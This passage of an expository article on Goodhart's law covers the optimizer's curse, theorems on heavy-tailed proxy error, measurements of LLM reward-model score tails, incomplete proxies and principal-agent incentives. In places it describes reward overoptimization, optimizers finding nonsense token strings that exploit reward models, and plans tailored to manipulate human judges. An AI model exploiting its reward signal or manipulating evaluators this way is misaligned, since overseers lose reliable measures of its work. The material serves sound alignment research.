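An agent that knows how the noise works can avoid these errors. For each option, it calculates the expected G given all the scores it has seen, then picks the option with the highest expected G. In the unlabelled example, it would prefer an option with a score of 2.25 to one with a score of 3.35. The expected G of the chosen option already accounts for everything that led to the choice, so the outcome matches it on average, however many options the agent compared. Luke Muehlhauser, in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, calls this solution "rather straightforward".

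The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it holds only if the prior and the error model are correct, and the scores alone often can't show whether they are. Suppose an agent sees 1,000 scores with a variance of 5. In the normal model, the scores would have the same distribution whether the goal had a variance of 4 and the error a variance of 1, or the other way round. In the first case k is 0.8, and a top score of 7.25 gives an expected G of 5.80. In the second k is 0.2, and the same score gives 1.45. Measuring the options again would reveal the size of any noise that changes each time, but to find a fixed mistake in the measure, the agent must observe G itself for some of the options.

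Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, accepts the Bayesian remedy for organizations that can compare many past estimates with measured results. Most of philanthropy lacks those data, and the essay argues that a prior made up to fill the gap only looks rigorous. Other corrections don't need a prior. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) developed estimates of the winner's true value that are as likely to be too high as too low, even after the selection. These correct the value expected from the winner but don't help choose a better option. Van Hasselt (2013) reports that no estimator of the highest true value in a set is unbiased in general, and that it is hard to choose a good one without knowing something about the distributions.

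Arbital adds that a wide search will also find flaws in the prior. The corrected estimate is also a measure with some error, and the agent is now selecting on it. Suppose Neyman's government shrinks every score properly, except that it has misfiled ten of the thousand noisy trials as precise. The highest of those ten scores will average 4.87, while the highest from the thousand trials that really are precise will average 4.58. A misfiled treatment therefore comes out on top slightly more than half the time. When it does, the government expects a benefit of about 3 and gets about 0.6. Ten filing errors in 2,000 trials are enough to spoil the choice, because picking the highest estimate favors trials whose scores were shrunk too little.

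The alignment researcher Abram Demski once held that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. The usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning assume that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is unlikely when the agent is much smaller than the world it is modelling. Demski thinks a weighted average of hypotheses that are all somewhat wrong is likely to be somewhat wrong too. It might withstand more optimization pressure, but it would still fail under enough of it.

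Demski puts more hope in *calibration*, which means that no one could improve the agent's estimates by systematically raising or lowering those of a given size. An agent that has often seen options with an estimate of 7 turn out to be worth 1.5 can learn to correct for this, even if its prior was wrong. This would remove much of the regressional effect where outcomes come back quickly and in large numbers. It helps less with extreme scores, because the agent has seen few of them, and *AISC team report* notes that the best actions are usually outside the range of cases where designers have much data about true value.

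## Heavy-tailed error

A higher score always means a higher expected value of the goal in the normal model, but not in Neyman's example with no upper limit on the noise. The difference comes from the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

### Why an extreme total usually has one extreme part

A normal distribution has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of draws more than 4 standard deviations above the mean are more than 5 above it. A power law has a heavy tail. If the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, then 51% of draws above 4 are also above 5, and 51% of draws above 40 are also above 50. Formally, an error has a heavy tail if e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. The exponential distribution is the borderline case and counts as light-tailed.

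When two independent quantities have an unusually high sum, their distributions determine whether it is more likely that both are moderately high or that one is enormous. If both are standard normal and the sum is 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, because each extra unit of a normal quantity lowers its likelihood by a larger factor than the last. If both follow the power law and the sum is 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 400,000 times as likely as 50 and 50, because each extra unit lowers the likelihood by a smaller factor than the last. With two exponential quantities of the same mean, every split is equally likely.

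The proxy M is the sum of G and the error. When both have light tails, a very high score usually contains some of each, but when both have heavy tails, it is nearly all G or nearly all error, depending on which has the heavier tail. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 forum post that later grew into a conference paper, warns that assuming a normal distribution by default can therefore be very misleading.

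### Exponential and power-law error

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases exactly. They assume that G and the error are independent, keep the top fraction of options ranked by M, and examine how G changes as that fraction shrinks.

Suppose the goal value G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the error is exponential with a mean of 0.1. An option with goal value g passes a threshold m if its error exceeds m − g. Once m is above 1, raising it further reduces every option's chance of passing by the same factor, so the distribution of G among the options that pass stays the same. M and G are uncorrelated among these options. Stronger selection therefore raises the average score but leaves the average G at 0.90, whether the top 10% or the top millionth is selected.

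When the error and the goal are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the selected options also goes to zero, though very slowly, while the average goal value keeps rising.

Power-law error is worse. Suppose the goal is spread evenly as before, and the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. M and G have a correlation of 0.96 before selection, so M looks like an excellent measure. But for any threshold m of 1.1 or above, the average G among the options that pass is m/(2m − 1), which falls as m rises.

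| Options kept | Threshold for M | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| All | none | 0.50 |
| Top 30% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Top 8% | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Top 1.2% | 1.2 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 560 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 in 2,700 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 850,000 | 10 | 0.53 |

This is overoptimization, and G eventually loses nearly all of its earlier gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain the decline by a property of power laws. In this example, an error known to exceed some large x averages 1.5 times x. An option with a low G needs a larger error to pass the threshold, so it tends to overshoot by more. Among the options that pass, those with lower G therefore tend to score higher, and M and G become negatively correlated.

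The goal's tail also matters. If G also follows a power law and the error's tail is thinner, the correlation among the selected options approaches 1 as selection gets harder, and M becomes a better guide. If the error's tail is much thicker, selection still becomes harmful, but only when it is harder. In one such case, where the error's standard deviation was 1/256 of the goal's, El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw the strong effect only when the selection kept about one option in 4 million.

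### A rule of thumb for how much to select

El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a practical rule from these results. Call the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the goal the *noise-to-signal ratio*, ε. If G and the error are independent, ε follows from the correlation ρ between M and G:

ε = √(1/ρ² − 1).

Under this rule, keeping a smaller fraction than ε can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9, ε is 0.484, so the limit is about the top half (El-Mhamdi and Hoang print 49%). At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few measures of things people care about come close to that, so if the rule held generally, most competitive selection would be too strict.

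But this limit doesn't hold generally. It comes from the case of a bounded goal with power-law error, and even there it gives only the order of magnitude. In the table above, ε is 0.3, yet the goal keeps improving until selection reaches the top 8%. For an evenly spread goal and a small power-law error, the peak comes when the fraction kept is about 0.29 times ε, or 4% at a correlation of 0.99. Under exponential error, selecting past a similar point neither helps nor harms the goal. When the goal itself has a power-law tail, the limit can be thousands of times stricter than necessary, as the one-in-4-million case shows.

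The rule is wrong for normal error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that, in this case, M stays informative among the selected options until the fraction selected falls to roughly e^(−1/(2ε²)). That fraction is 12% at a correlation of 0.9 and about one in 50 billion at 0.99, and the average value of the goal keeps rising even under stricter selection. Users can't determine which of these cases applies from a correlation measured across all options, because it provides almost no information about the tail.

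### Two theorems on selection by threshold

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more general results about keeping every option whose M is at least t, as t grows. (Both first appeared in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an appendix to the 2023 forum post.) Their theorem on heavy tails makes these assumptions:

- G and the error are independent.
- G has a finite mean.
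- The error is *subexponential*. This means that the probability that two independent errors add up to more than x, divided by the probability that a single error exceeds x, approaches 2 as x grows.
- The goal's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. For some p greater than 1, t^p × P(G > t) / P(error > t) approaches 0.

The average G among the selected options then returns to its average among all options. In the limit, selection achieves nothing. (The proof also assumes, for convenience, that G has a probability density.)

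Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed, and both power laws and log-normal distributions meet it. The 2 in its definition arises because the sum of two errors is huge when one of them is huge, and it could be either. With such errors, a high threshold hardly distinguishes between options with different values of G. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and the threshold is 1,000, an option with a G of 5 needs an error above 995, and its chance of passing is only 1.5% higher than that of an option with a G of 0. With standard normal error and a threshold of 10, by contrast, an option with a G of 1 is about 15,000 times as likely to pass as an option with a G of 0.

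The theorem on light tails has a shorter list:

- G and the error are independent.
- P(error > t + 1) / P(error > t) approaches 0 as t grows.
- G has a finite mean and no upper limit.

The average G among the selected options then grows without limit, with no further condition on the goal's tail. Normal error meets the condition on the ratio, but exponential error doesn't, because its ratio stays constant.

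If G and the error both follow power laws, the last assumption of the heavy-tail theorem requires the exponents of their tails to differ by more than 1. Suppose P(error > x) is 1/x³ and P(G > x) is 1/x^3.5, so that the error has a slightly heavier tail. About 99% of the options scoring above 10,000 do so because of error. The other 1% have an average G of about 14,000, which raises the whole group's average G to about 140, compared with 1.4 for an option picked at random. Harder selection would still raise the average G, even though someone who checked a few of the winners would probably see only failures, as may be the case in venture capital.

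The heavy-tail theorem also settles a question that El-Mhamdi and Hoang left open. In their numerical results for log-normal error and a bounded goal, the average goal appeared to rise, fall and then rise again to a better level than before, though they warned that the computation might be unreliable. Because log-normal error is subexponential and a bounded goal has no tail, the average must eventually return to where it began, even if the second rise is real.

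Kwa and colleagues checked the pattern by simulating best-of-n selection for n from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. G had a standard deviation of 2 and the error, in all but one case, had a standard deviation of 1, so most of the variation in the score came from the goal. With normal error, G rose steadily with n. In five of six combinations with log-normal errors or errors from a t-distribution (a bell curve with power-law tails), G began to decline at an n between about 100 and 1,000; in the sixth, it peaked much later. With error from a Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, G never rose noticeably above zero. The decline at n = 100 matters more in practice than the limit theorems because developers can easily draw a hundred samples.

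None of these independent cases can end below the starting point. Whatever the error is, a higher G makes an option more likely to pass the threshold, so the average G of the options that pass is at least the average G of all options. The post includes this result as an exercise.

### Weak, strong, benign and catastrophic

Kwa and colleagues call the return to the average "catastrophic Goodhart". A commenter on the forum post objected that ending up where one started is not a catastrophe, and that a company might read the result as permission to proceed at full speed. A co-author replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model completely losing an old skill when it learns a new one, and added that for a very capable system, acting no better than its untrained starting point could be disastrous.

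Other papers use different terms, or use the same terms with different meanings. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) revises El-Mhamdi's earlier terms. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), on the limits of optimization in general-purpose AI, mixes the two vocabularies.

| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Kwa and colleagues | Majka and El-Mhamdi | *Take Goodhart Seriously* |
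|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Not used | Not used | M and G become uncorrelated among selected options, but average G still goes to its maximum | The goal's tail is heavier than the error's, and optimization stays useful |
| Weak | M and G become nearly uncorrelated, and more selection is useless | Not used | Average G stays below some level short of its maximum | The correlation falls to zero, and optimization becomes useless |
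| Strong | M and G become negatively correlated, and more selection is harmful | Not used | Average G goes to its minimum | The correlation becomes negative, and average G falls |
| Catastrophic | A worst case in which average G falls without limit (also called "infinite") | Average G returns to its value without selection | Not used | Not used |

The power-law example, where the average value of the goal rises to 0.92 and falls back to 0.50, therefore counts as a strong case of Goodhart's law for El-Mhamdi and Hoang and a catastrophic one for Kwa and colleagues. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's formal definitions it is only weak, because the average never falls to the goal's minimum of 0. The normal model is weak in the 2024 paper and benign in the 2025 one.

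Much of the confusion comes from judging a proxy by its correlation with the goal among the selected options. In the normal model, that correlation vanishes as selection gets stronger, even though the goal rises without limit. A user who stopped selecting when the correlation reached zero would give up further gains.

### Measured tails of reward models

Whether the error of an actual reward model has a heavy tail is an empirical question. A language model with a limited output length has finitely many outputs, so its scores have a maximum and can't be heavy-tailed by the formal definition. Researchers instead look for a distribution that resembles a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. They measure the tail of M because they can't observe the error directly.

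In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal. Starling's had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear how heavy. The researchers then generated 16,000 short texts with the chat model Llama 2 7B-chat, and Starling's scores on those looked roughly normal.

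Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran a search algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's ordinary output, and the chat model would produce it with probability about e^(−1340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain about 0.02 points of average score. Keeping only the best-scoring ordinary outputs would gain far more for the same KL divergence. The search therefore found no sign of the rare, enormous scores that a heavy tail implies, although it tried only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences.

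In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) broadly agree with earlier work about ordinary text, stating that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. They also discuss attacks that search directly for token strings with abnormally high scores, and these strings can be nonsense. A reward model can therefore look light-tailed on normal output and still have extreme errors that an optimizer could reach.

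*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) measured the tail of the score distribution separately for each of 500 prompts, with 1,024 responses per prompt, and found tails ranging from light to heavy. Scores in the paper run from 0 to 1, and a heavy tail means that many responses score close to the maximum. The earlier results use "heavy" in a different sense, so this finding doesn't contradict them. It suggests that tail shape varies a good deal from prompt to prompt, which a histogram pooled over many prompts would hide.

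The shape of a score's tail also depends on its scale. To create heavy tails, Zhang and colleagues raised the absolute value of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and kept its sign. When they trained a language model on these scores with a KL penalty, its ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. But the transformation doesn't change how outputs rank, so best-of-n would pick the same outputs either way. So for selection by threshold, the tail of M is informative only on a scale where the error is independent of G. None of these measurements shows that a reward model's raw score is on such a scale.

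Independent light-tailed error can't explain why the goal eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and goal are dependent, because outputs with a large error have features that people dislike. They say OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### When the error depends on the goal

Readers of the forum post criticized the independence assumption more than any other. The error is defined as M − G, so there is no general reason for it to be independent of G. One critic pointed out that people usually worry about Goodhart's law because a proxy behaves differently in different domains. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world full of smiling dummies. A human expert can judge an ordinary research proposal fairly well but fails completely when the proposal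 is a work of superhuman manipulation, and that failure does not resemble random noise.

The post acknowledges that independence fails in practice and that training a model differs from selecting outputs above a threshold. One author defended the independence assumption as reasonable for a toy model, arguing that the properties that make a research plan better might vary separately from those that only make it sound better, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone. This is plausible for mild selection among ordinary plans, but much less so for the extreme scores the theorems cover, where a plan has probably been tailored to the reader's weaknesses.

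Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption in two cases. In one, G and the error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold m, the average goal among the selected options is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

The numerator is the covariance of M and G, and the denominator is the variance of M. The average goal therefore keeps rising as long as M and G have a positive covariance. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees this, but the weaker condition is enough. With a = 1 and b = 4, the average G rises by 0.2 per point of threshold if the error is independent, and by 0.125 if c is −0.5. If c is −1.5, M and G have a negative covariance, and the average G falls by 0.25 per point. If goal and error were always jointly normal, Goodhart's law would be a minor problem, because a user can check the sign of this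 covariance on ordinary data.

In their other case, the error has a heavy tail. G is exponential with mean 1, and the error is at least η. Given G, the probability that the error exceeds x is e^(−G((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)), where b now sets how quickly the error's tail falls. Large errors therefore occur mostly where G is small. Across all options, the error follows a power law, and the average G among options whose measurement exceeds a high threshold m is approximately (η/m)^(b−1). As m grows, this average goes to 0, the worst value G can have, so selecting options with very high measurements is far worse than choosing at random, which gives an average of 1.

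Here a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster. With η = 1 and a threshold of 100, the average goal is one ten-thousandth for b = 3 and one hundred-millionth for b = 5, the lighter tail. This apparent reversal of the earlier results comes from measuring optimization pressure by the threshold, since a threshold of 100 is a much stricter test when large errors are rarer. The difference disappears when one compares equal fractions. For example, keeping the top one in 10,000 leaves an average goal of about one ten-thousandth for any b. The dependence causes the fall in the goal in this example, and the weight of the tail only determines which score corresponds to which fraction.

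Selection can also stop improving the goal when the error is light-tailed and the measure is unbiased. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal G is standard normal. The measure's error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 where G is between −1 and 1, and the measure is exact everywhere else. As the selection threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass it are middling ones with lucky errors, and the average goal levels off at 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the threshold favours middling options near the top of their range.) If every option had the same error distribution, the average goal would grow without limit. Making the measure exact for the best options therefore makes selection worse, because those options no longer get lucky errors.

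El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. At every value of the goal G, the error has mean 0 and the same variance, but its tail becomes heavier as G becomes more negative. As selection gets harder, the average G of the selected options falls without limit. Checking the measure for bias and variance at every value of G would not reveal the problem.

That construction is artificial, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm, which is closer to a real product. The algorithm serves content to a user whose taste drifts towards what they have already seen, and the measure underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, M and G had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest M (61,099) had a G of only 986, while the highest G of any candidate was 56,539. The error comes from one wrong number in the model of the user, and it is largest among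 the candidates with the highest M.

Dependence between G and the error can also help. A commenter on the forum post suggested that heavy-tailed quantities might rise and fall together. Suppose that each option has a stake, such as the number of people a policy affects, and that G and the error are both normal quantities multiplied by that stake. If the stakes follow a power law, G and the error both have heavy tails. But the normal formula holds for any given stake with the same k, so the average G at a score of m is still k × m, which rises with the score.

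## When the link between measure and goal changes

In the models so far, every option had fixed values of M and G before anyone chose, and more optimization pressure only changed which option was chosen. A school that drills its pupils for a test changes how much knowledge a given mark implies. Suppose that knowledge and luck in the test both have a standard deviation of 1. Without drilling, pupils who score 2 above the average know 1 unit more than the average pupil. If drilling then adds 2 to every mark and teaches nothing, pupils with that same mark know no more than the average pupil.

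The drill is an intervention, so this is a causal effect. In an extremal effect, the options stay the same, but the search reaches a different region of them, where the relationship between M and G may be different.

### Extreme cases

Suppose an answer of L hundred words has a value of G = 10L − L², so value rises with length up to 500 words and falls after that. A developer has ratings only for answers of 100, 200 and 300 words, and fits the line M = 3.33 + 6L to them. M and G have a correlation of 0.995 on those answers.

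| Words | M | G | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 200 | 15.3 | 16 | −0.7 |
| 300 | 21.3 | 21 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 33.3 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 800 | 51.3 | 16 | 35.3 |
| 1,000 | 63.3 | 0 | 63.3 |

Some pressure towards longer answers helps, even beyond the range of the ratings. After 500 words the goal falls while the measure keeps rising, and a 1,000-word answer is worse than any answer the developer rated. The error is L² − 4L + 3.33, so for long answers it grows roughly with the square of the length. In the rated range, the line is never more than 0.7 points off, so if raters disagree by a point or two, the developer would need a lot of ratings to notice the curve.

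Manheim and Garrabrant use the term *model insufficiency* for cases where one formula holds everywhere but ordinary cases reveal only its simplest part. They distinguish this from a *change in regime*, where the formula itself changes beyond some boundary. In the 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Height helps in basketball, but Wadlow grew so tall because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A careful study of ordinary players wouldn't have predicted these problems, because ordinary players are tall for other reasons.

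Limits on what is possible can have the same effect. Garrabrant imagines options whose M and G follow a correlated normal distribution, except that no option can lie outside a circle around the average. With a correlation of 0.8 and a radius of 5 standard deviations, options with an M of 3 have an average G of about 2.4. At an M of 4.5, G can be at most 2.2, and the only option with an M of 5 has a G of 0. Someone who draws more samples and keeps the highest M therefore gets a better G at first, then a worse one. A correlation measured on ordinary options does not reveal this, because hardly any of them lie near the edge.

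### Attributes that the measure leaves out

A measure can also be accurate about everything it covers and still lead an optimizer astray because it covers only part of the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who gives a robot such a measure:

- A state of the world consists of L attributes, and the goal G rises with each of them.
- All the attributes draw on a shared resource limit. Once the world reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another.
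- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The proxy M rises with each of J attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest.
- The robot changes the world gradually, through possible states only, until M gets as close as it can to its maximum.

If the world eventually reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase a measured attribute and raise M further. This happens even if the robot is indifferent to the omitted attributes.

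Suppose 10 units are divided between two attributes, a and b. The goal is √a + √b, so each extra unit of an attribute adds less to the goal than the one before. The proxy is √a.

| a | b | M | G | M − G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 | −2.83 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 | −2.24 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 | −1.41 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.00 |

Starting from a = 2, optimization improves the goal until a reaches 5, and leaves it worse than at the start only after a passes 8. The last unit increase in a lowers the goal more than the previous four combined. In this example, M never overstates G, and it equals G where the optimizer has done the most harm. The important quantity is the change in the error, M − G. Between the first row and the last, the error rises by 2.83 and the goal falls by 1.08, so the proxy rises by 1.75.

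Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the measure. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The goal is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. An even split among all four would give 5 each, for a total of 20. If the optimizer ends up splitting everything equally between revenue and engagement, the total is 14.1.

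These losses have a limit, because nothing falls below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns losses without a limit, and has two conditions. First, for any value u, however low, the possible states with a goal value of at least u must form a *compact* set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or has a goal value below u. Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, where how far depends on u. If both conditions hold, optimizing any incomplete proxy that rises with its attributes eventually brings the goal down to u or below. The compactness condition is also necessary, because without it a robot can maximize some incomplete proxy while the goal keeps returning to an acceptable level.

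The harm from maximizing a depends on how low b can go. Suppose each attribute x contributes 1 − e^(−x) to the goal, and a and b again share 10 units. An even split gives 1.99. Maximizing a lowers the goal to 1.00 if b can't go below 0, to about −146 if b can fall to −5 (leaving 15 for a), and to about −22,000 if b can fall to −10. An attribute such as the number of trees in a forest can't go below zero, and whether losing them all is a moderate loss or a disaster depends on the goal.

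The theorem fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. If the goal is a + b, the robot can move all 10 units to a and the goal stays at 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three assumptions that together guarantee the compactness condition. First, the goal and the resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute. Second, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Third, an attribute's *sensitivity*, the gain in the goal per unit of resource, never rises as the attribute grows and eventually shrinks towards zero. The third assumption is reasonable for many goals because diminishing returns are common. The theorem also assumes that everything people care about competes for one limit, which is less reasonable. For example, a vaccination campaign judged on the number of children vaccinated may also improve school attendance.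 The theorem describes where the process ends if nobody stops it, and gives no estimate of how long the good phase lasts.

One remedy in the paper is to prevent the robot from changing the omitted attributes. If they stay at their starting values, and M measures the goal correctly at those values, every gain in M is an equal gain in G. But in the example with 10 units, a robot under this rule could do nothing, because it can raise a only by taking units from b. Designers would also have to protect attributes they had never thought of.

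Another remedy is for the person to revise the measure at regular intervals, or switch the robot off. This doesn't help against a robot that can waste resources. Such a robot might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in M, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. If the robot never wastes anything and works slowly relative to the time between revisions, the person can guarantee improvement by always rewarding the attributes the goal is most sensitive to. In the square-root example at a = 2, adding a unit to a raises the goal by about 0.35 and taking a unit from b lowers it by about 0.18, so the person rewards a. At a = 5 the two effects are equal in size, and the person stops.

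Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the remedies. At each step, the measure M covers the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the others constant. Under their assumptions, this converges to the best possible state. But all the interactive versions require the person to know how much each attribute currently matters, including those outside the measure. The designers of the recommendation service left out community well-being, which is so hard to measure that they would have trouble knowing when to start rewarding it.

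### Changing a correlate

M and G can be correlated because M causes G, because G causes M, or because something else, X, causes both. In all three cases, a regulator can select for a high G by selecting for a high M, but the cases differ in what happens when the regulator raises M directly or acts on something connected to it. In the table, an arrow points from a cause to its effect.

| Causal diagram | What the regulator raises | M | G | Example |
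|---|---|---|---|---|
| M → G | M | Rises | Rises | Making people wash their hands |
| G → M | M | Rises | Unchanged | Changing pupils' marks |
| G → X → M | X | Rises | Unchanged | Asking pupils for longer answers, which earn more marks but had been a sign of knowledge |
| M ← X → G | X | Rises | Rises | Teaching exam skills that raise marks in two tests |

The last case comes from Manheim and Garrabrant, who point out that M can still become less informative. Suppose that marks in one test predict marks in another mainly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If the teacher raises every pupil to the same level of test-taking skill, marks in both tests rise, but a pupil's mark in one test now predicts their mark in the other much less well. Nobody is worse off, but further selection by M achieves less.

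Data on past cases often can't show which diagram is right. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that filters applicants for programming jobs partly by their contributions to open-source software. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. In either case, applicants with more contributions are better programmers on average, and the filter works. Once applicants learn about the filter and contribute more, it keeps working only if contributing builds skill. The company could find out whether it does by getting a random group of programmers to contribute more and testing their skill later.

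### The Lucas critique

In economics, the link between two quantities often depends on people's expectations, and a new policy changes those expectations. Lucas raised this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to criticize the large statistical models that economists used to compare policies. Those models summarized how households and firms had behaved under past policies, so good short-term forecasts did not show that the models could predict the effects of a new policy.

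Lucas's best-known example is the Phillips curve, the observation that economies tend to produce more and employ more people when inflation is high. In Lucas's model, a baker who sees the price of bread go up can't tell whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. Only the former is a reason to bake more. Let τ² be the variance of individual prices around the general price level, and σ² the variance of the general price level around what people expected. The baker attributes a share

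θ = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

of any surprise in the price to demand for bread. This is the same formula as k in the normal model, because the baker is treating the price as a noisy measure of demand and shrinking it accordingly. Averaged over all producers,

output above trend = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation),

where β is how strongly producers respond to a better price for their own goods.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and everyone expects inflation of 2%. Output is then 1% above trend in years with 4% inflation, and an economist who plots past years sees a stable relationship. A government that keeps inflation at 4% to exploit this relationship gets the extra output only until people expect 4%. After that, output returns to trend and inflation stays high. If the policy also makes inflation harder to predict, the slope changes too. When τ² and σ² are equal, θ is one half, and if σ² triples, θ falls to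 one quarter.

The relationship in the old data was causal. Unexpected inflation did raise output, but economists could overlook expected inflation because it hardly varied while they were collecting the data. The policy then changed both expected and unexpected inflation. This is one way Goodhart's statistical regularity can collapse under pressure, even without noise or dishonesty.

The size of the effect varies from case to case. Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. Firms that understand this pattern have a reason to invest before the credit ends. By a rough calculation, introducing the credit has about 4.5 times the effect that economists would predict if they assumed firms expected it to last, though Lucas thought treating delays more realistically would lower the figure. He still thought economists could predict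 how people will respond to a policy if the government follows a known rule, but not if it makes a series of unannounced decisions.

### Paying for part of a job

The bakers respond to a policy without caring about the government's statistics. People whose pay depends on the measure respond more strongly. Economists call this a principal–agent problem, in which a *principal*, such as an employer, wants something done by an *agent*, such as an employee, who has separate interests and whose work the principal can only partly observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. One of its examples is a dispute at the time over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills tested.

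In the simplest version of the model, a teacher on a fixed wage is willing to work up to a certain number of hours, say 10. How tiring the work is depends only on the total hours, so the teacher is happy to divide them however the school asks. If the school then adds a bonus for test scores, only the hours spent on tested skills earn extra pay. The teacher therefore works longer but spends all the time on tested skills, however small the bonus.

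Suppose, as in the example of 10 shared units, that the value to the school is √t₁ + √t₂, where t₁ is hours on tested skills and t₂ is hours on everything else. If a teacher on a fixed wage splits 10 hours evenly, the value is 4.47. If a bonus gets the teacher to work 14 hours, all on tested skills, the value falls to 3.74. The teacher would have to work 20 hours to bring it back to 4.47, and the school would still have to pay the bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the school gets no value without the untested work, a fixed wage is the best of the contracts that pay a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance. This holds even if the test measures basic skills perfectly, so a more accurate test of the same skills wouldn't solve the problem.

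Real teachers care about more than their pay and rarely abandon everything else for a tiny bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula allows for partial shifts of effort. If the test has no noise, or the teacher doesn't mind risk, and the teacher does some of both kinds of work, the best bonus per unit of measured effort is

value of a unit of measured work − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units displaced),

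where "units displaced" is how much unmeasured work the agent gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If both kinds of work are worth 1 per unit and each unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best bonus is 0.5. If it displaces a whole unit, the best bonus is 0. With noise and an agent who dislikes risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero, because the agent needs compensation for an uncertain income.

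The displacement can also be negative. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines two tasks as *substitutes* if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and as *complements* if it makes further effort on the other easier. If teaching children to read makes it easier to interest them in books, each unit of measured work might add half a unit of unmeasured work, and the best bonus would be 1.5. The best incentive would then be stronger for an incomplete measure than for a complete one. To judge whether an incomplete measure is safe to reward, an employer therefore needs to know how the tasks affect each other, as well as how well the measure correlates with good work.

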